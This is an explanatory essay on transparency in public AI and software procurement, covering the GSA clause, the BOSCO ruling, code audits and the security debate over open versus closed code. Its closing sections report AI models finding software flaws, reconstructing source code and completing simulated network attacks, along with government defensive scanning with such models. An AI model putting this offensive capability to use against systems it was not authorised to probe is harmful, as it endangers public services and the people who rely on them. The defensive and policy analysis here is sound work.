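The right to test the live system is the strongest of these, because the agency doesn't have to rely on anything the vendor wrote. But it is of little use without test cases. Even with 200 past cases with known answers, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7% means only four extra mistakes, which could easily be chance. The notice rule's seven days start when the contractor identifies a problem, so a contractor that doesn't look for problems has nothing to report. If another company controls when the model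 is retired, the contractor only has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to get access to the successor.

GSA's first draft of its AI contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), would have banned every AI component that a foreign entity had made or controlled. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, replied that even American systems depend on foreign developers, data and open-source parts. In June GSA published a version that was milder for vendors, and stated for the first time that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) compares the two versions.

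GSA's revised AI clause drew more than 75 comments. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for other companies' models and urged GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia argued that the draft would shut out open-weight models, because their publishers never see government data and could not carry out duties to protect it. The trade group ACT (2026) wanted an exemption for open-source and open-weight developers that don't host services, and the contractors' association PSC (2026) also called the duties on open-weight developers unworkable.

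GSA accepted much of this, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports:

| Issue | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign AI | Banned, components included | Contractors to maximise use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control terms need not pass down to fully open models or open-source components |
| Duties on suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider it uses | Separate duties for four kinds of firm | Duties pass down only to subcontractors that handle government data |
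| AI inside office software | No exemption | Exempt in common commercial products | AI-enabled document and productivity tools covered |
| Suspending the system | Until the problem is solved | Until the problem is solved | At any time |
| Cost of shutting it down after termination for cause | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the fault | Capped at 25% of the order |

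The change on office software is good for oversight, since vendors often add AI to products that agencies already have. The exemption for fully open models rewards firms for publishing their data, though few leading models will qualify. Open-weight models, some of the best of which come from Chinese companies, do not qualify.

Civil liberties groups worried separately about the rules on ideological bias. Earlier drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", which the administration had aimed at what it considers ideological bias. The final clause drops most of that language but still lets the government test for "unsolicited ideological content". In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation says she does not know exactly what the phrase means. Officials can use such tests to find models that give wrong advice about benefits, but also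 to pressure vendors whose models give answers they dislike. If an agency published its questions and results after each round, outsiders could tell which it was doing. It would have to write new questions for the next round, because vendors could train their models on the old ones.

### The European model clauses

Public buyers in the EU can use a voluntary set of model contract clauses for buying AI, which build on terms from the city of Amsterdam. A group supported by the European Commission updated the clauses in March 2025. There is a full version for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest.

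The high-risk version covers AI of any kind, so a city could use it when buying a fraud model like Rotterdam's. It covers risk management, the quality of training data, documentation, logs and human oversight, and it gives the buyer a right to audit. The most useful term for the public requires the supplier to help the agency explain a result to the person it affects, including the main factors behind it and what would have led to a different one. GSA's clause has no close equivalent, and its summary of steps is for officials, but its terms on trying out a successor model are more exact than any ready-made terms available to European buyers.

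Buyers still need to turn general duties into requirements they can test before paying. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for a case-handling system: a caseworker must be able to override every recommendation, and the system must log both the recommendation and the final decision. An agency can check this in an afternoon with a few invented claims. It can later count how often caseworkers disagree with the model. If they almost never do, the human oversight is probably a formality. Abbasi and colleagues have not tried their scheme on a real purchase.

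Amsterdam's original terms also let the city tell the public about the choices and assumptions behind a system, but limited access to code and training data to auditors who kept them confidential.

### Auditors who promise to keep quiet

Confidential audits are about to become more common. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before anyone knows exactly what standards the auditors should apply.

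Companies can show a confidential auditor their models' weights, failed tests and incident records. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with the weights can find more than one who has to guess which questions will expose a problem. They say the auditor can use the weights to search systematically for inputs that make a model fail, or retrain it slightly to check for dangerous abilities it doesn't normally show.

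The public gets the auditor's conclusion without the evidence, so it matters a lot who chose and paid the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid that auditor a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. A judgment about an AI model is harder to recheck than a smokestack reading, so an AI auditor has more room to please the client. An agency could copy the arrangement by collecting a fee from every bidder and picking the auditor itself.

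Two audits of American hiring software show how much the right to publish matters. HireVue hired an outside firm to audit its software for assessing job candidates, and announced in 2021 that the results were favourable. Readers had to accept restrictions on use before they could download the report, and critics who did so found that the audit covered much less than the announcement suggested. Another hiring company, pymetrics, paid a team from Northeastern University to examine its source code, but the team kept the right to publish whatever it found. The team reported in 2021 that the code did carry out the company's promised test for bias between groups. Because the paper was public, readers could also see its statement that the team had not examined whether the software picked good employees.

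Even an honest auditor tests only what the contract covers. The doctor would ask about small towns because she works in one, but an auditor from the capital might test the sewage model only on national averages. A confidential audit therefore works better if outsiders can submit questions beforehand, and if the auditor publishes the scope, the tests and the error counts while keeping the weights and the personal files private. The auditor should also identify the exact version of the model tested, by its fingerprint or, if the vendor hosts the model, by remote attestation.

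Confidentiality also needs an exception for faults that are hurting people. If an auditor finds that a fraud model singles out young mothers, the vendor may reasonably want a few weeks to correct it before the finding becomes public. After that, the contract should let the auditor tell the public.

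## Trade secrets and the legal right to see the code

A vendor may let a confidential auditor examine its code and still refuse to show the code to the public. It usually says the code is a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that the law protects because its owner keeps it confidential. Publication permanently ends that protection. Copyright survives publication, so the vendor could still sue a rival that copied its program line by line. But copyright would not stop the rival from reading the program, learning how it works and writing its own version.

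### The vendor's argument

The case against making vendors publish has four steps:

1. Firms invest in better methods because they can keep them secret.
2. If an agency publishes the code, rivals can copy the methods.
3. Some firms therefore stay away from the tender, and the rest charge more.
4. The public loses more from this than it gains from being able to read the code.

There is good evidence that secrecy encourages investment. The economist Ivan Png compared American states that strengthened their trade secret laws at different times and found that companies did more research afterwards, mainly large companies and those in high-technology industries. But secrecy matters less to a firm that doesn't need later sales to recover its costs. The vendor in the Swiss example, which gets a million francs for its allowance module, recovers its costs on delivery. A firm that spent ten years and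 its own savings on a case-management product, and now sells it to forty governments, still depends on further sales.

How much a competitor could learn from the code depends on the program. The allowance module mostly restates public regulations, and a competent competitor could write its own version from the statute. A method for telling apart the DNA of three people in one sample is worth far more to a competitor, because no statute explains how to do it.

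There is little direct evidence on whether disclosure terms deter bidders, but one American case supports the vendors' claim that they do. In 2005 North Carolina began to require makers of voting machines to deposit all their source code and let officials and the political parties have it reviewed. Diebold, then one of the largest makers, said its machines contained software from Microsoft and others that it had no right to hand over. It asked a court to shield it from penalties, lost, and withdrew from the state, even though the law did not require the code to be published. Its competitor Election Systems & Software accepted the terms and was for years the only certified supplier there. However, an exemption for standard components would have solved the problem Diebold cited.

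Evidence from France suggests the opposite. In 2012 the government told its agencies to give open-source software more weight in their purchases. Frank Nagle of Harvard Business School compared France with similar countries and estimated that the policy raised the number of new IT companies by 9% to 18% a year. Software patents fell, which fits the idea that firms rely less on exclusive rights when their customers want open code. Nagle did not count bids, and French agencies kept buying plenty of closed software, so his study offers little evidence of how a firm would respond if ordered to open an existing product.

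In the auction model from the discussion of public bidding, a disclosure term that drives away one of three firms raises the expected price from 15 million to 16.7 million. If it drives away one of ten, the price rises by only about 0.2 million. In the lock-in example, software that only the vendor could change accounted for 2 million of the cost of switching, so an open design could save the agency up to that amount at renewal. On these invented figures, the agency roughly breaks even with three bidders and gains with ten, before counting the benefit of any faults that outsiders find.

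The argument for secrecy is weak for code that an agency commissions and pays for, and much stronger for a product the vendor also sells elsewhere. Swiss law makes a similar distinction through its exception for third-party rights. An agency that isn't sure which case it faces could ask every bidder for two prices, one with publication of the code and one without. The difference would measure how much each vendor values secrecy, and would give researchers data they have lacked.

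### BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain's Supreme Court has decided the easier case, in which the state owned the program. Poorer households can get an electricity discount called the *bono social*. The 2017 rules set income limits by household size and raise them for people such as single parents and victims of gender violence. Some groups, including large families and pensioners on the minimum pension, qualify whatever their income.

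A program called BOSCO checks the applications. An electricity company enters the applicant's details, BOSCO consults government databases, and the company sees a green or red flag that it has to follow. According to the Supreme Court's judgment in the case (Tribunal Supremo, *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025*, 2025), a refusal normally comes without reasons. Showing the company only a flag protects applicants' privacy, since the company doesn't need to know who is disabled or what anyone earns. But applicants have no other way to find out why they were refused.

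Everyone already receiving the discount had to reapply by the end of 2018. FSFE's *The social value of the freedom to study source code* reports that about 1.5 million households were approved, down from 2.4 million under the old scheme, although an estimated 4.5 million met the criteria. The rules had become stricter and many people may never have applied, so these figures don't show that BOSCO was at fault. But rejected applicants began to contact Civio, a Madrid non-profit that investigates public bodies. One was a retired widow who had applied on the basis of her income. According to FSFE, BOSCO automatically rejected her, although she was entitled to the discount as a pensioner even if her income was over the limit.

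On 17 September 2018 Civio asked the responsible ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, its test results and the source code then in use. The ministry did not reply, which counts as a refusal under Spanish law. In February 2019 the national transparency council ordered the ministry to release everything except the code, which the council considered protected as intellectual property.

The ministry handed over a functional analysis, which described what the program was meant to do, and a list of applicant types and how BOSCO should respond to each. With these and the applicants' stories, Civio could compare the program's behaviour with the rules. *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, published by Civio, dates the group's discovery of significant errors to 2019, six years before Civio won the right to see the code. Civio told the courts that BOSCO refused widows who qualified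 and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention.

Documents like these can expose a mistake in the design, such as a missing category of pensioner, but not a mistake that a programmer made while turning a correct design into code. Civio wanted the code so it could check for more errors.

### Two defeats and a victory

A court rejected Civio's claim in December 2021. The judge thought the two documents already showed how BOSCO worked, and that it worked correctly. He noted that if BOSCO lacked the data to decide, it asked the applicant for papers rather than refusing her. He also held that an official body, not a program, makes the decision, and that anyone refused the discount can challenge it. The National High Court agreed with the result in April 2024.

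Both courts relied on two technical reports. In one, a senior government IT official warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach tax and social security records or to mine cryptocurrency on the ministry's computers. In the other, the national cryptology centre wrote that revealing source code makes any application's weaknesses more severe.

The Supreme Court overturned both rulings on 11 September 2025, but it rejected Civio's argument that BOSCO was in effect a regulation written in computer language and therefore not covered by copyright. The judges held that BOSCO is a computer program like any other and that the state owns the copyright. Under Spain's transparency law, however, an agency that cites a protected interest to refuse a request must show that the refusal is proportionate, given the harm that release would do and the public's interest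 in the information.

Applying that test, the judges gave the state's copyright little weight. They reasoned that copyright exists to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that this purpose is much weaker when a public administration writes a program to carry out its legal duties and does not compete in a market. They thought the ministry could easily reduce the remaining risk of unauthorized use by forbidding Civio to share the code, or by having it sign a promise of limited use or confidentiality.

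The judges accepted that releasing code carries some security risk. But the cryptology centre had described a risk common to all software, so treating it as decisive would have exempted every public program from the transparency law. The government had not shown a specific danger from releasing BOSCO's code, which contained no applicants' data. The judges weighed the risk against the number of people an automated error can affect, the lack of reasons given for refusals, and the lack of an independent authority to check such programs. They also disagreed with the first judge about the two documents, holding that a description of how a program works does not let anyone verify that it follows the law.

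### How far the ruling reaches

The court said that transparency about automated decisions "may require, on occasions, access to the source code" (in translation), and it ordered that the BOSCO code be given to Civio, not to the public. Civio claimed more than the court decided when it wrote after its victory that the ruling applies to any program that public administrations use and that affects citizens.

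The right to see the code is less certain for vendor-owned programs, for at least three reasons. First, the judges discounted copyright mainly because the state had created and owned BOSCO, whereas a company that licenses its product to forty governments can argue that it created and owns the code. Second, the transparency law also protects "economic and commercial interests", a ground that the lower courts did not rely on and the Supreme Court did not need to weigh. Third, the law covers only information that a public body holds, so if the vendor runs the system on its own servers and never delivers the code, the agency has no code to release.

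The ruling still helps someone who requests a vendor's code. Spanish law lets people request information that an agency acquired as well as information it produced, so they can request a purchased program that the agency holds. The agency would have to explain what harm disclosure would do and consider releasing part of the code. The case for disclosure would be strongest if the program decides who gets a social benefit without giving reasons, and if the vendor wrote it specifically for the agency. An agency can improve the public's chances of seeing the source code by requiring in the tender that the vendor deliver it, even if the agency does not plan to publish it.

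The precedent also applies only in Spain. FSFE notes that French law has treated source code as an administrative document since 2016, though French courts have sometimes blocked access. In the Netherlands, an FSFE volunteer asked for the code of an app for watching parliamentary debates, and lost.

### After the ruling

The ministry had still not handed over the code at the end of 2025, according to Civio, which made enforcing the judgment one of its goals for 2026. No handover appears to have been announced since. In August 2026 the Digital Freedom Fund, which finances legal work on digital rights, described a €25,000 grant to Civio. According to *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026), Civio will use the grant to request other programs, including ones used in social security and employment services, and to record the arguments agencies give for refusing. Civio expects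 to take two or three of the refusals to court.

Delay does harm even if the code eventually arrives. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in use, and the rules have changed since. Civio can learn from the old version why people were refused in 2018, but not whether the present program is right. If the ministry delivers only the present version, the old errors may have disappeared along with the evidence. Civio needs both versions and proof of when each was used.

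A strict promise of confidentiality could also make the victory much less valuable. If Civio were forbidden only to publish the code, it could still describe a fault and say who was affected, but if it could not discuss anything it read, the public would learn nothing new.

The regional government of Galicia, in north-west Spain, uses an AI system to match unemployed people with vacancies. It refuses to share the model, and the regional transparency commission has backed the refusal. Civio has appealed to the Galician high court. The government and the commission argue there that publication would deprive the government of its "return on investment" and cause unspecified security problems, according to Civio's *La Comisión de transparencia gallega y la Xunta se niegan a compartir* (21 September 2026).

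It is odd for a job centre to defend a return on investment, because the main return on a public matching system is that people find work, and they will find it just as easily if outsiders can study the model. The argument would make sense if Galicia planned to license the system to other regions, but then Galicia could say how much income it expected. The argument would also make sense if a contractor owned the model and expected to resell it, but then the BOSCO ruling would be less help to Civio.

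Civio says the Supreme Court already dismissed the security argument in BOSCO. The judges dismissed a vague risk, so Galicia could still succeed by describing a concrete one. For instance, it might show that the model reveals something about the jobseekers whose records were used to train it. The court could address that concern by letting researchers test the model in a secure room.

An outsider would also have to check the Galician system differently from BOSCO. BOSCO's code has to follow a decree, so a lawyer and a programmer can compare the two line by line. But no decree sets out which jobseekers should be told about which vacancies. To find out whether the system passes over older women, for example, Civio would have to run the model on invented applicants, as reporters did in Rotterdam.

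### A breath tester in New Jersey

Courts have more power over a vendor when they can refuse to use its product. In *State v. Chun*, people accused of drink-driving in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath tester made by the German company Dräger. A conviction could rest on the machine's reading alone. Dräger at first resisted showing its source code, but the state's Supreme Court wanted the code examined before it ruled. If the court had rejected the machine, the police could no longer have used it to prove their cases. Dräger agreed to a review under terms that kept the code confidential.

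One software firm examined the code for the defendants and another for Dräger. They found a fault in how the program stored measurements. The machine normally took two breath samples, and a third if the first two differed too much. With a third sample, the program could run out of the space set aside for the data and report a wrong result.

Among many other complaints, the defendants' experts said the program averaged the first two readings in a series, then averaged the result with the third, and so on, which does not give each reading equal weight. For readings of 60, 60, 60 and 100, the ordinary average is 70, but this method gives 80. The experts also said the code fell short of normal industry standards. Dräger's side replied that untidy code can still measure alcohol accurately.

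In March 2008 the court accepted the Alcotest as generally reliable, with conditions. The state had to have the storage fault corrected, and until then courts had to make sure that results based on three samples were calculated properly. The court also lowered the minimum breath sample from 1.5 litres to 1.2 litres for women over 60, because many older women cannot blow 1.5 litres and could be charged with refusing the test. Experts learned of this problem from studies of people's lungs, and could not have found it by reading the code.

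Both sides seem to have exaggerated. The review found a fault that could have affected a verdict, so the defendants had good reason to ask for it. But the review did not destroy the machine's credibility or, as far as anyone has shown, Dräger's business.

### Wexler on secrets in criminal trials

Other American courts have refused defendants such a review. In 2015 a California appeals court let the maker of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples, withhold its source code from a man accused of murder. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler criticised that decision in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues that criminal courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege, which is a right to withhold relevant evidence because it is commercially valuable.

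Wexler mainly argues that trade secret law protects firms against unfair competition, and a criminal defendant is not a competitor. When two companies sue each other, judges routinely order one to show its secrets to the other's experts under a protective order, with penalties for anyone who leaks them. She argues that the same safeguards are enough when the person seeking access is facing prison. A trade secret privilege in criminal cases would give defendants less access than business rivals get, and would tempt vendors to call almost anything a secret.

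Developers mainly reply that reading the code is a poor way to test such a program. Mark Perlin, who founded the company behind TrueAllele, has pointed to validation studies in which scientists ran the program on DNA mixtures whose contributors they knew. He also said that reading its 170,000 lines of code at ten lines an hour would take one person about eight and a half years. Developers add that protective orders can fail and that a small company with one product might not survive a leak.

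For most defendants, the validation studies probably matter more than the code, but they cover only the version and the kinds of sample that the scientists tested. New York City's crime laboratory had also validated its own DNA program. In 2016 a federal judge ordered the laboratory to show the source code to a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, who found a function that dropped some of the data from the calculation. The laboratory's published account of its method had not mentioned this function. Perlin's estimate of eight and a half years assumes that a reviewer reads every line at the same speed. Nobody checks a program that way, and AI tools can now search code of that size far faster. A New Jersey appeals court heard the estimate in 2021 and still ordered access for the defence.

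Wexler's reasoning also applies well to benefits. Like a defendant, a widow who has lost her electricity discount does not compete with the software company. Her claim is weaker in that she does not face prison and may have other ways to prove that she qualifies.

### Inspection by experts only

If a court lets experts see the code and keeps it from everyone else, a vendor with a real secret loses very little. The reviews in New Jersey and New York show that experts working this way can find faults. For a standard product that the vendor sells elsewhere, expert access is usually a better first demand than publication, because a judge is more likely to grant it and the vendor is more likely to bid.

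The New York case shows the main drawback of protective orders. While it was in force, the order barred Adams from publicly discussing what he had found in the code, so defendants in the many other cases where the laboratory had used the program could not use his work. The public learned the details in 2017, after the news organisation ProPublica asked the judge to lift the order. There was little commercial interest to protect, because the program belonged to a city laboratory that was already replacing it.

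The other drawback is cost. The New Jersey defendants could share lawyers and experts because they were challenging the same machine at the same time. Someone who has lost a discount of a few hundred euros a year will not hire a software firm. A group of claimants, an organisation like Civio or a public ombudsman needs to request the inspection instead. The agency or vendor should pay for it if the experts find a serious fault.

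As with audits, it also matters who chooses the expert. A neutral expert appointed by the judge costs less than one for each side, but may miss a question that a party's own expert would raise, such as one about widows. In New Jersey, the two firms disagreed about nearly everything except the storage fault, which made that finding hard to dispute.

An agency can settle most questions about access to the code in the contract, before anyone is refused a benefit. The vendor would agree to show its code to a qualified expert named by a court, an ombudsman or a group of claimants. The expert could not copy the code, and could not work for a competitor for a year or two. If the expert found a fault, the vendor would get a few weeks to correct it, as in a confidential audit. The expert could then describe the fault in public, but not publish any of the code.

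## Does publishing the design make a system easier to attack?

An agency that owns its code has no trade secret to protect, but it may still refuse to publish the code because attackers would read it too. Spain's government made this argument about BOSCO. Cryptographers have long answered it with a principle from the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that an army's cipher system should be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The modern version is that a system should stay secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except the key. It is safer to rely on keeping the key secret because an army can change a key in minutes, while a new design takes years.

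Suppose a health ministry tracks flu with 200 sewage sensors, and someone wants to cause a false alarm by sending it fake readings. If each sensor signs its messages with its own secret key, the ministry can publish the message format and the signing method, and a forger without a key still can't forge a valid signature. A thief who takes a sensor apart gets one key, which the ministry can cancel. If a secret message format were the only protection, the same thief could forge readings from all 200 sensors, and the ministry would have to change the software in every one.

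### Rules that people can game

Kerckhoffs's principle does not apply to a system whose rules stop working once people know them. If a tax office checks every expense claim above £5,000 and publishes that figure, cheats will claim £4,999. Changing the figure helps only if the office keeps the new one secret.

Random checks help, because the office can publish the odds and keep secret only which claims are drawn, as it would a cryptographic key. But random checks alone are expensive. If the office checks one claim in 20, a false claim for £4,999 makes money on average unless the penalty is more than about £95,000. If it checks one in five, a penalty of about £20,000 is enough, but the office has to do four times as many checks. Most tax offices will therefore want some secret rules as well. Claimants gradually work out those rules anyway, since anyone who files enough claims learns which ones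 get through.

Agencies can easily take this argument for secrecy too far. People can game a rule only if what it measures is easy to change. Rotterdam's fraud model raised the scores of young mothers who spoke poor Dutch, and knowing that would do little to help a cheat. The case for keeping eligibility rules secret is even weaker, because the law already sets out who qualifies for a benefit. Sometimes the agency even wants people to game the rule, as when restaurant owners buy a working fridge because they know inspectors look for one.

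### Anderson's model

For most public software, the question is whether publishing the code helps attackers more than it helps defenders. In 2002 the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* that, under reasonable assumptions, it helps both equally.

In his model, testers find a program's easy flaws first, so each further flaw takes longer to find. Suppose one flaw turns up on average once in 10 hours of testing, another once in 100 hours, another once in 1,000, and so on. After 100 hours of testing and repair, the remaining flaws together turn up about once every 210 hours, and after 1,000 hours, about once every 2,100 hours. In general, the failure rate after a long period of testing is roughly K/t, where t is the testing time and K is a constant that depends on the program.

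Now suppose that hiding the source code makes an hour of searching only a quarter as productive, for testers and attackers alike. With K = 10 and 10,000 hours of testing, the figures are:

| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, in hours' worth of work with the source | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Attacker's work needed per flaw, in the same units | 1,000 | 250 |
| Real hours the attacker needs for each unit of work | 1 | 4 |
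| Real hours the attacker needs per flaw | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If hiding the code slows testers and attackers by the same factor λ, an attacker finds flaws exactly as fast as if the code were open, whatever λ is. The testers leave more flaws behind, which makes the remaining flaws λ times easier to find per unit of work, but the attacker does only 1/λ as much work per hour.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, explained that the result holds only under the standard assumptions of reliability theory, and that some readers had misread it to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. The model is more useful for finding out what makes openness help attackers more than defenders, or the reverse, in a real system.

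*Security and open source*, a reply to Anderson, points out that people treat security flaws differently from other bugs. If a program gets the square root of 2 wrong, its users avoid that calculation, whereas some people will work hard to trigger a security flaw on other people's computers.

### Repair time, helpers and attackers

Anderson's result compares how fast attackers and defenders find flaws. But finding a flaw protects no one until someone repairs it, and publishing the design does not make an agency's repair team work faster.

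Suppose attackers and defenders are each looking for the same flaw, and each side is equally likely to find it on any given day. If the code is closed, each takes 100 days on average. If it is open, each takes 50. The table shows the chance that attackers find the flaw before the defenders have repaired it:

| | Repair takes 5 days | Repair takes 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Closed code | 52% | 73% |
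| Open code, no outside helpers | 55% | 85% |
| Open code, with helpers who cut the defenders' average to 25 days | 40% | 80% |

If attackers find a flaw at a daily rate a, defenders find it at a daily rate d, and repair takes R days, the chance that attackers find it before it is repaired is 1 − d/(a + d) × e^(−aR). With instant repair and no outside help for the defenders, this chance is 50% whether the code is open or closed, as Anderson's symmetry would suggest. Publication makes the system safer if outsiders help and repair is quick, but more dangerous if repair is slow, even with outside help.

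These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why people on both sides can cite real cases. Swiss Post's voting system had expert readers and a regulator that could suspend it, while OpenSSL had so few readers that Heartbleed went unnoticed for two years.

Attackers can also concentrate their effort. A foreign intelligence service that wants tax records can put 50 people on one system for a year and tell nobody what they find, while volunteers are spread over thousands of projects and choose the ones that interest them. The attackers need only one flaw that works, but the agency that runs the system has to repair all the serious ones. This is a stronger reason to pay for inspection than to keep the design secret, because a team with that much money can attack a closed system too.

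### NHS England closes its code

Until 2026 NHS England published much of its own software on GitHub, in line with its standard that new code should be open and reusable. That spring the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit, got early access to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability that was available only to selected organisations. The lab used it to find flaws in open-source software that the NHS uses, and its director, Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, warned NHS England. HSJ (2026), a health service journal, reported him as saying that the flaws were not unique to the NHS but could seriously affect its public services if exploited.

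On 29 April NHS England told its staff to make every repository private by 11 May. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* quotes the order, which allowed public code only for an "explicit and exceptional need" that the organisation's Engineering Board had approved. Teams had until 6 May to ask for an exemption. NHS England said it was worried that AI models could take in large amounts of code and draw inferences from it, including from design decisions and configuration details that nobody had meant to reveal. A spokesperson said the restriction was temporary while the organisation assessed the new models.

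Saif Abed, who runs a cybersecurity consultancy, told Digital Health News that this was a sensible temporary step, and that he expected NHS England to publish an assessment of the threat and a funded plan to address it. Harbuz, who had reported the flaws, said that restricting access to the code would not improve security. FSFE's *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argued that the order would make it harder for independent experts to help, while attackers could still study existing copies and probe the running services.

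On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets technology standards for British departments, and the science ministry published their own guidance, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. They told public bodies to keep code open by default. GDS accepted that published code can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty" and that AI may increase this advantage, but it judged that the danger comes mainly from flaws in the code and slow repair. It also warned that making code private can reduce the urgency to fix it, and that private code changes over time until nobody can safely publish it again.

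Under the guidance, a team that wants to close its code has to write a short threat model that identifies the attacker, what they would gain from publication and how harm would follow. Exceptions should be narrow and time-limited. Spain's Supreme Court asked for much the same when it refused to accept a general security risk as a reason to withhold BOSCO's code.

Kimmich and John (2026), in *Open by Default After AI*, point out that the guidance does not name NHS England and that nobody clearly has the power to enforce it. They write for OpenUK, which promotes open technology, and consider the closures plainly wrong, but they report that counts of the closed repositories in mid-May ranged from nearly 200 to more than 850, depending on the source. Terence Eden (2026), who used to lead the NHS's work on open technology, gave the lower figure in *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat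 from Open Source* and wrote that a friend had already archived all of the organisation's repositories.

The withdrawals continued through November, when Näder (2026) reported for FSFE in *Public code does not stay public by itself* that four NHS-related organisations had removed about a third of their repositories from public view since May, at least 152 of them since the start of September. These included software for vaccination and screening services, standards for exchanging data, and code that produces health statistics. FSFE campaigns against such closures, and teams may have retired or moved some of the repositories for ordinary reasons, but those reasons are unlikely to explain the removal of a third of the total. Six months is also a long time for a temporary measure.

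NHS England had a reasonable case for briefly closing some of its code. If someone reports serious flaws that will take weeks to repair, hiding the affected code may delay an attacker who has not yet copied it. This justifies closing only the affected repositories, and only until they are repaired. It does not justify closing code that produces statistics, which is of little use to an attacker and lets outsiders check the figures. In *The Code The British Government Doesn't Want You To See (Any More)*, List (2026) looked through a volunteer's archive of code that various British public bodies had withdrawn and found web pages, data analysis and odd bits of server software, with no sign of state secrets.

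Closing the code late also achieves little, because anyone who wants the spring version can probably still get it from the archive. NHS England can hide only what it has written since, including the repairs, so outsiders who knew about a flaw in May can no longer tell from the public code whether anyone has fixed it.

### What AI changes for open code

AI helps both attackers and defenders find flaws faster. Suppose both sides in the race search ten times faster while repair times stay the same. If a repair takes 60 days, attackers now win more than 99% of the time, whether the code is open or closed. If it takes five days and there are no outside helpers, they win 70% of the time against closed code and 82% against open code. Secrecy therefore gives almost no protection to an agency that repairs slowly, but it still gives some to one that repairs quickly.

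The agency can do better than either figure if it runs the same AI tools over its code and repairs what they find before publication. Attackers with similar tools will then find much less. British officials have tried something close to this on code that was already public. *When AI Leaves the Lab*, their case study, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine government organisations scanned that code with frontier models. The teams made 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some findings were already known and under control, but others were new and critical. The teams fixed all the critical ones and saw no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

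They began with public code partly because it had passed checks before publication, so departments could share it with AI companies with little further review. Closed systems had to wait for the second phase, which meant the open code was protected sooner in this case.

The fees do not cover the staff who checked the results, which was the harder part. The models produced possible flaws much faster than people could confirm them, and each confirmed flaw still had to go through the normal repair process. The programme has grown anyway. By December 2026, two pilots had produced 1,352 findings in 548 repositories across 18 departments, according to *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026). The government says it has fixed all the critical ones and is spending another £24 million. It has not published a breakdown by severity, so outsiders cannot tell whether the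 average finding was a serious flaw or a missing precaution.

Outsiders have also been searching for flaws. *Researchers 'god-tier' flaws and leaked credentials in UK government's open source codebases* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the security firm ControlPlane used ordinary commercial Claude models to examine 349 public codebases from 33 British public bodies and found problems in two-thirds of them. The Planning Inspectorate, which rules on planning appeals, had left a working login credential for its internal document sites in its published code for 18 months.

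This is the best recent evidence for NHS England's side, because publication itself created the exposure, and for 18 months no friendly reader seems to have reported it. But the Inspectorate had published a key by mistake, and Kerckhoffs held that keys should stay secret. The Inspectorate had to cancel the key, because closing the repository would not have helped against anyone who had already copied it.

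Downloadable models also catch up quickly with the strongest closed models at hacking. In July 2026 AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. If that gap held, attackers could have downloaded something like April's Mythos Preview by November at the latest. Early access to a new model therefore gives defenders only a few months to make repairs.

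### What AI changes for closed code

AI also weakens the protection that secrecy gives. Programmers can reconstruct equivalent source code from a finished program, as volunteers did by hand for the video game Super Mario 64. This is slow for people, but it suits an AI agent, which can compile each attempt and automatically check whether the result matches the original.

An attacker can do this only with a copy of the program. A vendor hands out copies when it sells voting machines, breath testers or sewage sensors, or puts an app on people's phones, so it should assume that a determined attacker can recover much of how these products work. When a benefits system runs on the agency's own servers, outsiders see only its web pages and the answers it gives, so keeping the code private still hides some of how the system works.

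Keeping a design secret hides less from attackers than it used to, because they can also probe a running service from outside, and AI models have become good at breaking into whole networks. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which the institute thought would take a person about 20 hours. By December two OpenAI models, GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had beaten the hardest simulated network the institute had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A simulation is easier to attack than a real network with alert staff, but eight months is a short time for such a test to become outdated.

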